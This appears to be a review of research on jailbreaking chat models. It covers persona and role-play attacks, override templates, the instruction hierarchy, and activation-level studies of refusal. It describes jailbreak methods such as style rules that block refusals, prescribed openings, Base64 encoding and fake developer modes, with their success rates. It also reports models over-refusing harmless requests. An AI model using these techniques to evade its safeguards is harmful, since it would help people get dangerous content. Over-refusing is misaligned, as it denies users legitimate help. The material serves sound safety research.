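The earliest figures describe models that are long out of date. Zhuo, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking*, tested the ChatGPT version of 15 December 2022. Two of the researchers wrote 100 requests for unsafe, unethical or illegal help. ChatGPT answered two of them when asked directly, and persona prompts got answers to 95 of the other 98. The same two researchers judged the replies and agreed on every one. The study is small, and its account of the method is loose. Its example prompts are requests for songs and poems, which set a form of writing more than a character.

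In a separate test, Zhuo and colleagues asked ChatGPT to say something toxic as each of 43 notoriously rude characters. Perspective API, a program that rates how offensive a text is, classified 42 of the 43 answers as toxic.

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, worked on a much larger scale, with 90 personas and more than 500,000 replies from GPT-3.5 in March 2023. They put the persona in the system prompt, which ordinary users can't set. In the main test, they asked the model to say something bad about a country, religion, profession or other subject. They measured how often it responded and used Perspective API to score the toxicity of its responses from 0 to 1. They asked each question five times and kept the highest score.

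| Persona | Probability of responding | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| A good person | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| A normal person | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Dictators (average) | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| A bad person | 0.96 | 0.62 |

People usually quote the result for the bad person persona, which raised toxicity to almost six times the default. The normal person is arguably more informative, because it nearly tripled the chance of a response while toxicity hardly rose. Businesspeople show the same pattern more strongly. Giving the model a persona other than its usual assistant character seems to have made it refuse less, even when the new persona wasn't hostile, and the persona then determined how toxic the response was.

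Personas can also change answers that a model would have given anyway. Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, used personas chosen to suit each of 43 harmful topics. A GPT-4 judge classified the replies:

| Model | Harmful replies, no persona | Harmful replies, with persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
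| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

The researchers checked 300 replies by hand and found that the judge had missed about a third of the harmful ones, so the true rates were probably higher.

The increase in these figures reflects both lost refusals and slanted answers, because some of the direct questions were harmless as worded. One asked about the roles of men and women in society. A model can answer that question harmlessly, so a rate near zero without a persona doesn't mean that it refused. With a persona, GPT-4 replied that women belong in the home. The highest average rates were for xenophobia (96.30%), disinformation campaigns (82.96%) and sexism (80.74%), topics on which a character's opinions can themselves be the harmful content.

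### Wrong answers to harmless questions

A persona that affected only refusal would not change answers to questions that no model has a reason to refuse. Salinas and Morstatter (2024) tested this in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* with 11 ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, checking whether a sentence is grammatical, and solving school mathematics problems. They ran 11,000 questions through the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, with and without popular jailbreak templates.

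A template that gave GPT-3.5 an evil persona cut its accuracy from 78.6% to 60.4%. Fewer than 3% of the model's replies were invalid, so nearly all of the loss came from wrong answers rather than refusals. Opening the prompt with a greeting lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

On the largest Llama 2 model, the same template cut accuracy from 65.0% to 18.0%. Despite its size, this drop is weaker evidence of changed answers, because the score counts both invalid and wrong replies as failures, and invalid replies to this template became more common as the Llama models got larger.

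The work on the jailbreak tax left open whether fixed, shared templates make answers worse. The template in the GPT-3.5 result did, with a relative loss of about 23%. The model may have given wrong answers because it was playing a malicious adviser, who has no reason to label film reviews correctly. Either way, the persona changed the model's answers to questions that weren't sensitive. Anyone who uses a jailbreak template to get a model to label hate speech, as some researchers do, risks getting the labels the persona would choose.

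### When the role doesn't hold

Role-play fails most plainly when the model refuses the role. Salinas and Morstatter tested two other popular templates, one presenting an amoral adviser and the other a simulated ChatGPT without its usual rules. With either template, GPT-3.5 gave invalid replies, mostly refusals, to about 90% of their harmless questions. Accuracy fell to 6.3% and 4.1%.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, report a similar effect on harmful requests. Their hand-written jailbreaks include more than role-play, so the figures don't isolate its effect. On the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the jailbreaks succeeded 24.7% of the time and direct requests 22.2%. On the November version, the jailbreaks succeeded only 3.1% of the time and direct requests 33.8%. That protection gap of minus 30.7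 points is very close to the minus 31.3 that Shen and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 that November. On GPT-4 Turbo, the jailbreaks lowered the success rate from 9.7% to 2.6%. Most of the DeepSeek models in the study showed little difference between jailbreaks and direct requests, so whether a known template triggers refusal depends on the developer's training. Fixed role-play templates now fail almost every time on the 2026 models that researchers have tested.

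A model can also take the role and play it harmlessly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model compared each performance with the character's listed traits and deducted points for inconsistencies. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with most of the drop between flawed but good characters (3.14) and selfish ones (2.71). The models struggled most with deceit and manipulation, and often substituted crude aggression.

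Yi and colleagues found that highly safety-aligned models were particularly poor at playing villains. This fits the idea that the assistant's habits continue to affect other roles, but the study measured how well the models acted. A model could play a poisoner unconvincingly and still name a real poison, so a low score doesn't show that it would withhold dangerous information.

A model may take up a role and later drop it during a longer conversation. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, the role of an information broker who helps with insider trading. At first it consistently gave unethical information. The user then asked a series of ordinary questions, including how a hobby trader should do research, and the model's internal state moved back towards its normal range. When the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, the model refused in half of the runs,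 although no one had told it to drop the role. The ordinary questions seem to have returned the model to its usual role as an assistant, because assistants often get requests for practical explanations.

### How a persona appears inside a model

Lu and colleagues tracked that movement by measuring how far a model is from its assistant character. As a model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, then look for directions in that space that correspond to a property of the text.

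Lu and colleagues wrote prompts for 275 roles, from consultant and lawyer to ghost and demon, and had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same 240 questions in each role. A language model judged whether each reply was fully in character, partly in character (still identifying itself as an AI), or not in character. They then averaged the activations over the replies that showed each role.

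The main difference among the roles was much the same in all three models. Consultants, reviewers and similar professionals lay towards one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures towards the other. The models' default manner lay very near the professional end. The researchers defined a direction, the assistant axis, from this contrast:

assistant axis = average activations in the default manner − average activations when fully in other roles

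The direction seems to come partly from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations of two base models along it, the models increasingly described themselves as therapists or consultants might. Later training apparently built the assistant from the kinds of helpful people that the network could already imitate.

The test of whether the axis affects behaviour used 1,100 combinations of persona and harmful question from the dataset of Shah and colleagues. Depending on the model, the questions drew harmful replies 0.5% to 4.5% of the time on their own and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the personas. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end of the axis significantly reduced the rate with personas. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama suggested organising a boycott where it had previously suggested vandalism.

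A model's position on the axis only partly predicts whether it will give harmful answers. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question on the next turn. Distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harmful replies, between 0.39 and 0.52. Models playing angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers. This agrees with the ChatGPT figures from Deshpande and colleagues, where leaving the assistant role made a response more likely and the character determined its tone.

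Lu and colleagues also tried to hold the default persona in place. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum value *τ* for the model's position along the axis and corrects the activations whenever they fall below it:

*h*′ = *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the assistant axis scaled to length one, and *h* · *v* is the position along it. If the minimum is 10 and the position is 4, the bracket equals −6 and the formula moves the activation 6 units towards the assistant. If the position is 12, the bracket equals 0 and nothing changes. The formula therefore has little effect on a model that is already behaving as the assistant.

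Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. That is a large effect for such a narrow change, but more than a quarter of the jailbreak attempts would still produce harmful replies. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings by comparing results on these same kinds of test, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. None of the three models was among the most capable at the time, and none used step-by-step reasoning in the experiments.

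A single axis captures only part of a persona. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) examined how a persona changes the relations between concepts. It used one-sentence system prompts to give eight open models a liberal or a conservative American persona, then located more than 9,000 common words along 33 scales, such as good to bad and soft to hard. Each scale was computed from the model's activations for pairs of opposite words.

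In Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, a word's position between liberal and conservative had almost no relation to its position between good and bad (a correlation of 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer the liberal end also lay nearer the good end (0.75). Under the conservative persona, words nearer the conservative end did (0.79). The personas changed many associations at once, in a way that matched how partisans write. The differences between the two personas were similar across all eight models, and they resembled the differences between simpler language models that the researchers had trained separately on liberal and conservative texts.

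### Changed judgement or changed style

A persona might change what the model treats as an appropriate answer, or it might change only the style. In the second case, the model would share the same knowledge in a different voice because its refusal training didn't cover that voice.

Some evidence favours the style reading, as a persona doesn't seem to disrupt a model's representation of ordinary facts. Kozlowski and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's activations. They trained the probes on uncontroversial statements, without a persona. The probes stayed accurate on such statements under both political personas, apart from one kind whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

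Role-play also does not erase the difference between harmful and harmless requests in a model's activations. Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured the separation between their activations as a percentage of the separation for direct requests. In the later layers of three models, requests that were answered only with role-play kept 75% to 80% of that separation at the request itself, but only 9% to 14% at the last tokens before the reply. Where the model still refused despite the role-play, 26% to 30% remained at those last tokens. Gemma showed the same pattern, and its direct requests had no extra system prompt to complicate the comparison.

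So the activations still mark a request as harmful, but the mark has less effect by the time the answer starts. When Chowdhury and colleagues restored the missing difference at those last tokens, refusal returned, reaching 100% at the best settings. That shows these activations can control refusal, although the researchers tested the edits on the same requests they had derived them from. In later tests on new requests, related edits also raised the refusal rate for harmless ones, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. A later section covers the internal direction that other researchers have linked to refusal.

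Other results indicate that personas change more than the style of a reply's opening. With Salinas and Morstatter's evil persona, the model made mistakes on film reviews and grammar. Kozlowski and colleagues also trained probes to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, again without a persona, then applied them to contested actions. For actions that conservatives usually approve of, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona, depending on the kind of probe, and 67% to 97% under the conservative one. The probes read the activations before the model had written any of its reply, so the wording of the answer can't explain the difference.

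The experiment can't rule out that the probes were picking up what the character would approve of, while the model's own standards stayed the same elsewhere. But if the character's standards shape the reply, this distinction makes little difference to what the user receives. Kozlowski and colleagues studied political personas and didn't test jailbreaks, so extending their findings to harmful requests is an inference.

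The information broker is the best single case against the style reading. When Lu and colleagues replayed that conversation with capping, Qwen still played the broker, but it steered the user towards ethical alternatives or refused. Because Qwen could keep the broker's voice without giving harmful information, the voice alone is unlikely to explain why it gave that information in the original conversation.

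## Override templates and the conflict between obeying and refusing

Override templates don't need a character or a scene. In some, the user claims an authority they don't have, for example by saying they are testing the model for its developer, or announces a mode in which the usual rules no longer apply. Others don't mention the safety rules. They include style requirements that rule out the wording of a refusal, or specify how the reply must begin. Each requirement looks harmless, but a model that follows all of them can't write its usual refusal.

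In June 2024, Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* described an override that relies on claimed authority. Over several messages, the user asks the model to keep its guidelines but add one under which it answers every request and attaches a warning where it would have refused. When Microsoft tested the technique that spring, seven models from six companies complied with requests on topics from explosives to political content. The company gave no success rates, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

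### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in the way developers train chat models. They call one of them competing objectives. Training teaches a model to continue text fluently, to follow instructions and to be safe. These aims usually agree, but a prompt can force a choice between them. When a template imposes rules of style, Wei and colleagues think the process goes like this:

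1. The rules are harmless in themselves, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. The model therefore avoids the words that normally start a refusal.
2. With those words less likely, the reply is more likely to open as an answer.
3. In pretraining text, writers rarely begin to answer a question and then abruptly refuse, so the model carries on with the answer.

A template that dictates the reply's opening words goes almost straight to the third step. Role-play also relies on the model's tendency to continue a reply the way it began.

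The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities that its safety training didn't cover. Base64 is a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned it well enough to follow encoded instructions, but its safety training probably included no examples of refusing encoded requests. Ciphers, unusual output formats and translation can exploit the same mismatch. This explains attention-shifting templates better than overrides, which usually put the request in plain language.

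Both explanations were hypotheses, because OpenAI and Anthropic didn't disclose enough about their training for outsiders to check them directly. Wei and colleagues instead built attacks based on each explanation and tested whether they worked.

### What happened when the rules were reversed

The experiment covered GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all from spring 2023. The main set had 32 harmful requests. Half came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half from Anthropic's safety testing, so the developers had already worked on getting their models to refuse requests like these. The researchers tried 30 prompt conditions, including the direct request, and labelled the replies by hand. For some of those conditions, the table gives the share of the 32 requests that each model answered.

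| Condition | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3% | 0% |
| Style rules that exclude refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Prescribed opening | 22% | 0% |
| A plain greeting as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Request and reply in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Best combination of methods for that model | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks succeeds | 100% | 100% |

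Wei and colleagues reversed the rules in the list so that they invited the language they had previously banned. GPT-4 went from answering eight of the 32 requests to answering none. Since the prompt still contained a long list of style instructions, the content of the rules must have produced the effect.

The reversed rules may have encouraged refusal, but this could have exaggerated the difference only slightly, because GPT-4 had answered just one of the direct requests. The evidence from prescribed openings is weaker. Replacing the opening with a greeting reduced GPT-4's answers from seven to two, while Claude answered none with either opening.

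Two popular templates from Jailbreak Chat claimed to put the model in a developer mode. They got answers to 53% and 50% of the requests on GPT-4, 78% and 97% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 0% and 9% on Claude. Both also used role-play, so these figures don't measure the effect of claimed authority alone. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. That training seems to have been rather indiscriminate, since Claude also refused a harmless request inside the role-play templates. It also left Claude open to other attacks.

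The researchers then tried the three best attacks on 317 requests they hadn't seen while designing them. GPT-4 wrote the requests, and the set included only those that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked directly, so the baseline success rate was zero. The best single attack succeeded on 93% of the requests with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude. The paper's headline figure of over 96% counts a request as a success if any of the attacks worked on it. On the new requests, counting this way added three percentage points over the best single attack for GPT-4 and ten for Claude. The strongest attacks combined style rules and prescribed openings with encoding, so their success doesn't favour one explanation over the other.

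### The instruction hierarchy

If a model gives every instruction equal weight, a user's claim that the rules have changed can count for as much as the rules themselves. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that this equal weighting was a main cause of jailbreaks, prompt injections and similar attacks. They proposed that models rank instructions by source, with the system message first, then the user's message, then text from tools such as web searches. OpenAI later added a developer message between the system and user messages, so its own rules outrank those of a business building on its models.

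Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, wrote the rule out formally. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th source, counting down from the top. At each level:

- *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, if at least one reply is in both sets
- *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁, if no reply is in both

Suppose the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN. If the user asks for a reply in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions, so it should write in Spanish without giving the PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, the instructions conflict, and the model should disregard the user's. This holds even if the user claims that someone has lifted the ban, because that claim also comes from the user.

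Wallace and colleagues taught the ranking by example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels. They then trained the model to reply as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise proceed.

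Compared with a version trained without these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo trained this way was 63% better at resisting attempts to extract the system message. It was also over 30% better at resisting jailbreaks, although the training examples included none. However, it wrongly refused more often, particularly when users asked harmless questions about the system message or put harmless requests inside jailbreak templates.

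The jailbreak result is hard to interpret because, according to the paper's appendix, the jailbreaks were in the system message, which has the highest rank. If so, the ranking gave the model no reason to reject them. The model may instead have learned to refuse text that resembles an attack, which would also explain why it refused harmless requests inside jailbreak templates.

In Microsoft's tests of Skeleton Key, GPT-4 resisted the override when it was in a user's message but not when it was in the higher-ranked system message. Microsoft concluded that the separation between the two was working. However, the separation doesn't stop people who use the model through its API, because they can write the system message themselves.

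### How well models keep to the ranking

In early 2025, most models failed to keep to the ranking even in trivial conflicts. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models contradictory instructions about matters such as length, language and capital letters. The models followed an instruction given alone 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the system and user messages conflicted, each model's average rate of following only the system message was between 9.6% and 45.8%. Geng and colleagues also found that models responded more to signs of social authority in the text than to the intended ranking, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes. This may help explain why claiming authority in an ordinary user message can work.

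*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on nine tasks, including translation, tool use and guarding a password. GPT-4o scored 91.9 when all the instructions were in one message and agreed, and 70.0 when lower-ranked instructions conflicted with higher ones. Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 92.3 to 14.0. Qwen-2 72B, the best open model under conflict, scored 47.8.

Scores were much higher in *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), though its tasks were different. It tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between the system message and the user. Average compliance with the system message was 84.6%. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1%, and Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4%.

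These averages hide large differences between rules. Models followed restrictions on topic and stance 93.8% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. On directly conflicting requests, compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system message reinforced its rule, partly by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it. Zhang and colleagues had found little benefit from simply stating the ranking in the prompt. The newer models or the more specific warnings could explain the difference.

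A system message normally comes first, has its own technical role and reads like a policy, so it's impossible to tell from a benchmark score which of these a model is responding to. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated them by sending identical text in different positions and roles to 14 open models. When a policy placed first in the system message conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model followed the later instructions in most cases. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained on the ranking, followed the policy in most of the conflicts in which they acted.

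The system role gave little protection by itself. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, all the models followed a policy less often when it was in the real system message than when the same text arrived as a labelled user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The models also rarely pointed out conflicts. Laddha and colleagues found that at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged.

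### Size or training

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve either of their two problems. They attribute competing objectives to what training rewards. In the version of RLHF on which OpenAI based GPT-4's training, the quantity to maximise was roughly:

preference score − *β* × distance from the earlier model + *γ* × fit to pretraining text

*β* and *γ* are the weights on the last two terms. A larger model trained on the same formula still has to trade safety against those terms. Mismatched generalisation could get worse as models grow, because each new ability may need its own safety training. Similarly, a filter that can't read Base64 can't recognise a harmful request written in it. Wei and colleagues therefore called for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the models they protect.

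Their own results fit this argument only in part. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't interpret Base64, and the attack succeeded on only 3% of requests, with 91% of outcomes unclear. On the more capable GPT-4, it succeeded on 34%. But the developer-mode templates worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two models presumably differed in their safety training as well as in size, so the comparison can't confirm or refute the argument.

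Comparing different sizes of model within a family is a better test of the effect of size, although the available results concern the instruction hierarchy rather than jailbreaks. Geng and colleagues found that Llama 70B followed the higher-ranked instruction 16.4% of the time, hardly more often than the 8B version, at 10.1%. GPT-4o followed it 40.8% of the time, less often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, at 45.8%. In the Qwen 3 family, without step-by-step reasoning, the smallest model followed the policy placed first in 8.9% of conflicts, and a model more than 20 times its size did so in 6.1%. Gemma 4 31B scored 95.6% on a benchmark where the larger Qwen 3 235B, from a different developer, scored 60.4%.

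Training made a clearer difference. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with a rule in a higher-ranked message, such as keeping a password secret. An attacking model wrote lower-ranked messages to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, then tested and revised them, so the attacks adapted as the defence improved. Code checked whether each reply kept the rule, which avoided a weakness of judge models. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judge models tend to prefer replies that obey the user and violate the system message, and that most of those it tested did worse than random guessing on examples from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

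Some training tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and the model lost reward if it refused them. Training without these tasks lowered average helpfulness on the researchers' safety tests from 0.773 to 0.613. The full training raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. It also improved resistance to fake system messages hidden in lower-ranked text. These messages closely resemble overrides that claim authority.

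In a harder test, 127 people were offered cash bounties for getting past the models' rules and could revise their attacks as often as they liked. Although they made more attempts per task on the retrained model, they succeeded on only 11.7% of tasks, compared with 36.2% for the original. The retrained model was slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model was 66%, down from 71% for the original.

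These results support the claim that scale alone isn't enough, since a model of unchanged size became much more robust. Wei and colleagues also suggested that fully resolving competing objectives might require developers to bring human values into pretraining. Fine-tuning gave Guo and colleagues a large improvement but not a complete solution, because when they trained another model to attack the finished one, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily.

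### When no higher instruction forbids the answer

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction. If the system message says only that the model is an assistant, ranking messages by priority still permits a harmful answer, so a refusal has to come from the model's safety fine-tuning.

Overrides that work through style are especially hard to handle with a hierarchy that ranks instructions by source. Users are normally allowed to decide how a reply should sound, and such a template may contain only style instructions and the request itself. Both come from the user, so there is no conflict for the ranking to resolve.

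A model can therefore respect the ranking well and still be comparatively easy to jailbreak. In a joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were best at following the system message when users pushed against it, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3, but generally resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. The comparison is inexact because people had developed the conflict prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, which may have favoured Claude, and errors by the automated grader made Claude look worse in one jailbreak test.

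Developers can create the missing conflict by putting safety rules in the system message. Guo and colleagues added a written policy there for each category of disallowed content. With these policies, the retrained GPT-5-Mini gave unsafe replies 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original model, and remained about as helpful. The test used difficult conversations modelled on real ChatGPT use rather than jailbreak templates, so it measures how well the model applies a policy more than how well it resists attempts to override one.

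## What happens to refusal inside the model

Researchers who can inspect a model's internals can study a template's effect on the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes, as well as on its replies. They do this by comparing activations for different prompts. Comparing characters this way produced the assistant axis, and comparing harmful requests with harmless ones gives a direction linked to refusal.

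### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced this direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave chat models a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted:

refusal direction *r* = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

They took the activations from the formatting tokens between the user's request and the reply. At that point the model has processed the whole request but has not written anything. To find how strongly a new prompt expresses the direction, researchers scale *r* to length one, which gives *u*, and project the prompt's activation *x* onto it:

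projection = *x* · *u*

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A high projection means the prompt resembles the harmful requests in this respect, and a low projection means it resembles the harmless ones.

As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose the activations average (5, 4) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so *u* is (0.8, 0.6).

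| Prompt (invented) | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmless request | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Average harmful request | (5, 4) | 6.4 |
| One harmful request, made directly | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| The same request in template A | (1, 2) | 2.0 |
| The same request in template B | (8, 1) | 7.0 |

Both templates move the activation by 5 units. Template A moves it back along the refusal direction, so its projection onto that direction drops almost to the level of a harmless request. Template B moves it at a right angle to the refusal direction, which leaves the projection unchanged. If refusal depends on the projection, only template A will work as a jailbreak.

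Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in all 13 open chat models they examined, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Weakening the direction in the activations made the models answer harmful requests, while strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga.

That result shows that refusal depends on the direction, but it doesn't show that jailbreak prompts work by lowering the projection. Arditi and colleagues tested this on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, with one adversarial suffix, a seemingly nonsensical string found by a computer search for text that defeats refusal. Adding the suffix to 128 harmful requests reduced the expression of the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests. A random string of the same length left it high, so the extra text alone didn't cause the drop. The test didn't include role-play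 or override prompts, so it doesn't show whether they have the same effect.

Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know what the direction represents. They computed it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could stand for harm or danger as easily as for refusal.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need requests where one is present without the other. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused. They examined versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 at two points in the prompt.

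When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the request were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last formatting token before the reply, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model had answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations therefore seem to carry separate signals for whether a request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it.

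Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the harmfulness and refusal signals have different effects. They added a question to each request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the models to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A harmful request therefore called for a word of agreement instead of a refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness signal on a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at "No". Without the added question, strengthening either signal made the models refuse, so counting refusals alone would not have revealed the difference.

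With jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal dropped overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar pattern with role-play.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B: DAN-style persona prompts, the adaptive attack PAIR, and CodeAttack, which hides the request in program code. The table shows the typical signals when an attack succeeded.

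| Attack | Harmfulness signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | high | low |
| PAIR | low | high |
| CodeAttack | low | low |

The result for persona prompts makes sense because a fixed template leaves the harmful request in plain words. PAIR rewrites the request and CodeAttack disguises it, so both can make it look harmless.

PAIR's high refusal signal is harder to explain because the model answered anyway. That shouldn't happen if refusal simply follows the projection. PAIR also doesn't fit one of the paper's summaries of its findings, that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the reply.

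If the harmfulness signal persists through a jailbreak, a developer can use it to detect the attack. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from this signal and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text. On persuasive prompts that had jailbroken Qwen 2, their detector was right 75% of the time, while Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time. Such a detector would presumably do worse on attacks like CodeAttack, which also lower the harmfulness signal.

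### What different jailbreaks have in common

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) tested whether different jailbreaks change activations in the same way. It applied 26 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests on seven open models. The types included persona templates, style rules that exclude refusals, prescribed openings and adversarial suffixes. The models came from several families, had 3 to 14 billion parameters and were safety-trained by different methods.

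For each type of jailbreak that worked well enough, researchers subtracted the model's activations for the direct request from its activations for the same request with the jailbreak. They averaged this difference over 282 requests to get a jailbreak vector, which describes the typical shift in activations the jailbreak produces.

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the four less protected models, the average cosine similarity between jailbreak vectors ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. A vector for happiness and one for translation into Italian, an unsuccessful jailbreak, were much less similar to the rest.

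A vector from one type of jailbreak could also stop other types. On Vicuna 13B, subtracting an evil-persona template's vector stopped all 260 previously successful jailbreaks in the sample, including overrides. With a random vector of the same size, 66% still worked. The three better-protected Llama models gave similar results, but so few jailbreaks worked on them that the samples contained only 37 to 50 examples.

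Ball and colleagues suspected that the common element was a drop in the harmfulness signal. Successful jailbreaks lowered it in most of the models, but the size of the drop did not match how often they succeeded. Asking for the answer as a poem lowered the signal more than almost any other type of jailbreak, yet succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. On Qwen 14B, the evil-persona template succeeded about 96% of the time with a comparatively small drop, which fits Chua and colleagues' finding on personas.

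The drop in harmfulness still seems to explain much of what the jailbreaks share. Removing the harmfulness component from the vectors made them worse at stopping jailbreaks. On Vicuna 13B, the average jailbreak success rate after subtracting a vector rose from 2.3% to 48.0%. On MPT 7B it barely changed, from 4.5% to 6.6%, so this model must depend on something else.

Their harmfulness measure may also have picked up some refusal. They took it from the end of the instruction and validated it by showing that it could make a model refuse. When they averaged over the whole request instead, the drops in measured harmfulness were smaller in every model except MPT 7B. This may partly explain why they found a more general loss of the harmfulness signal than Zhao and colleagues.

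### Predicting which jailbreaks will work

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes to predict whether each attempt would succeed from the model's activations at the prompt's last token. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes were right over 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. This means a model's activations contain a good deal of information about whether a jailbreak will work before the model starts its response.

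The probes did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Kirch and colleagues trained them on all but one of the most effective methods and tested them on the remaining one. Average accuracy was between 41% and 64% on four of the models, depending on the model and the kind of probe, and between 74% and 79% on Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt.

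The probes may instead have transferred poorly because the methods differed greatly in how often they worked, with a median success rate of 26% on Ministral and a maximum above 90%. A probe could do well by identifying the method and predicting its usual result, but that wouldn't help with a new method. The poor transfer is therefore only weak evidence that the attacks work differently inside the model. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features.

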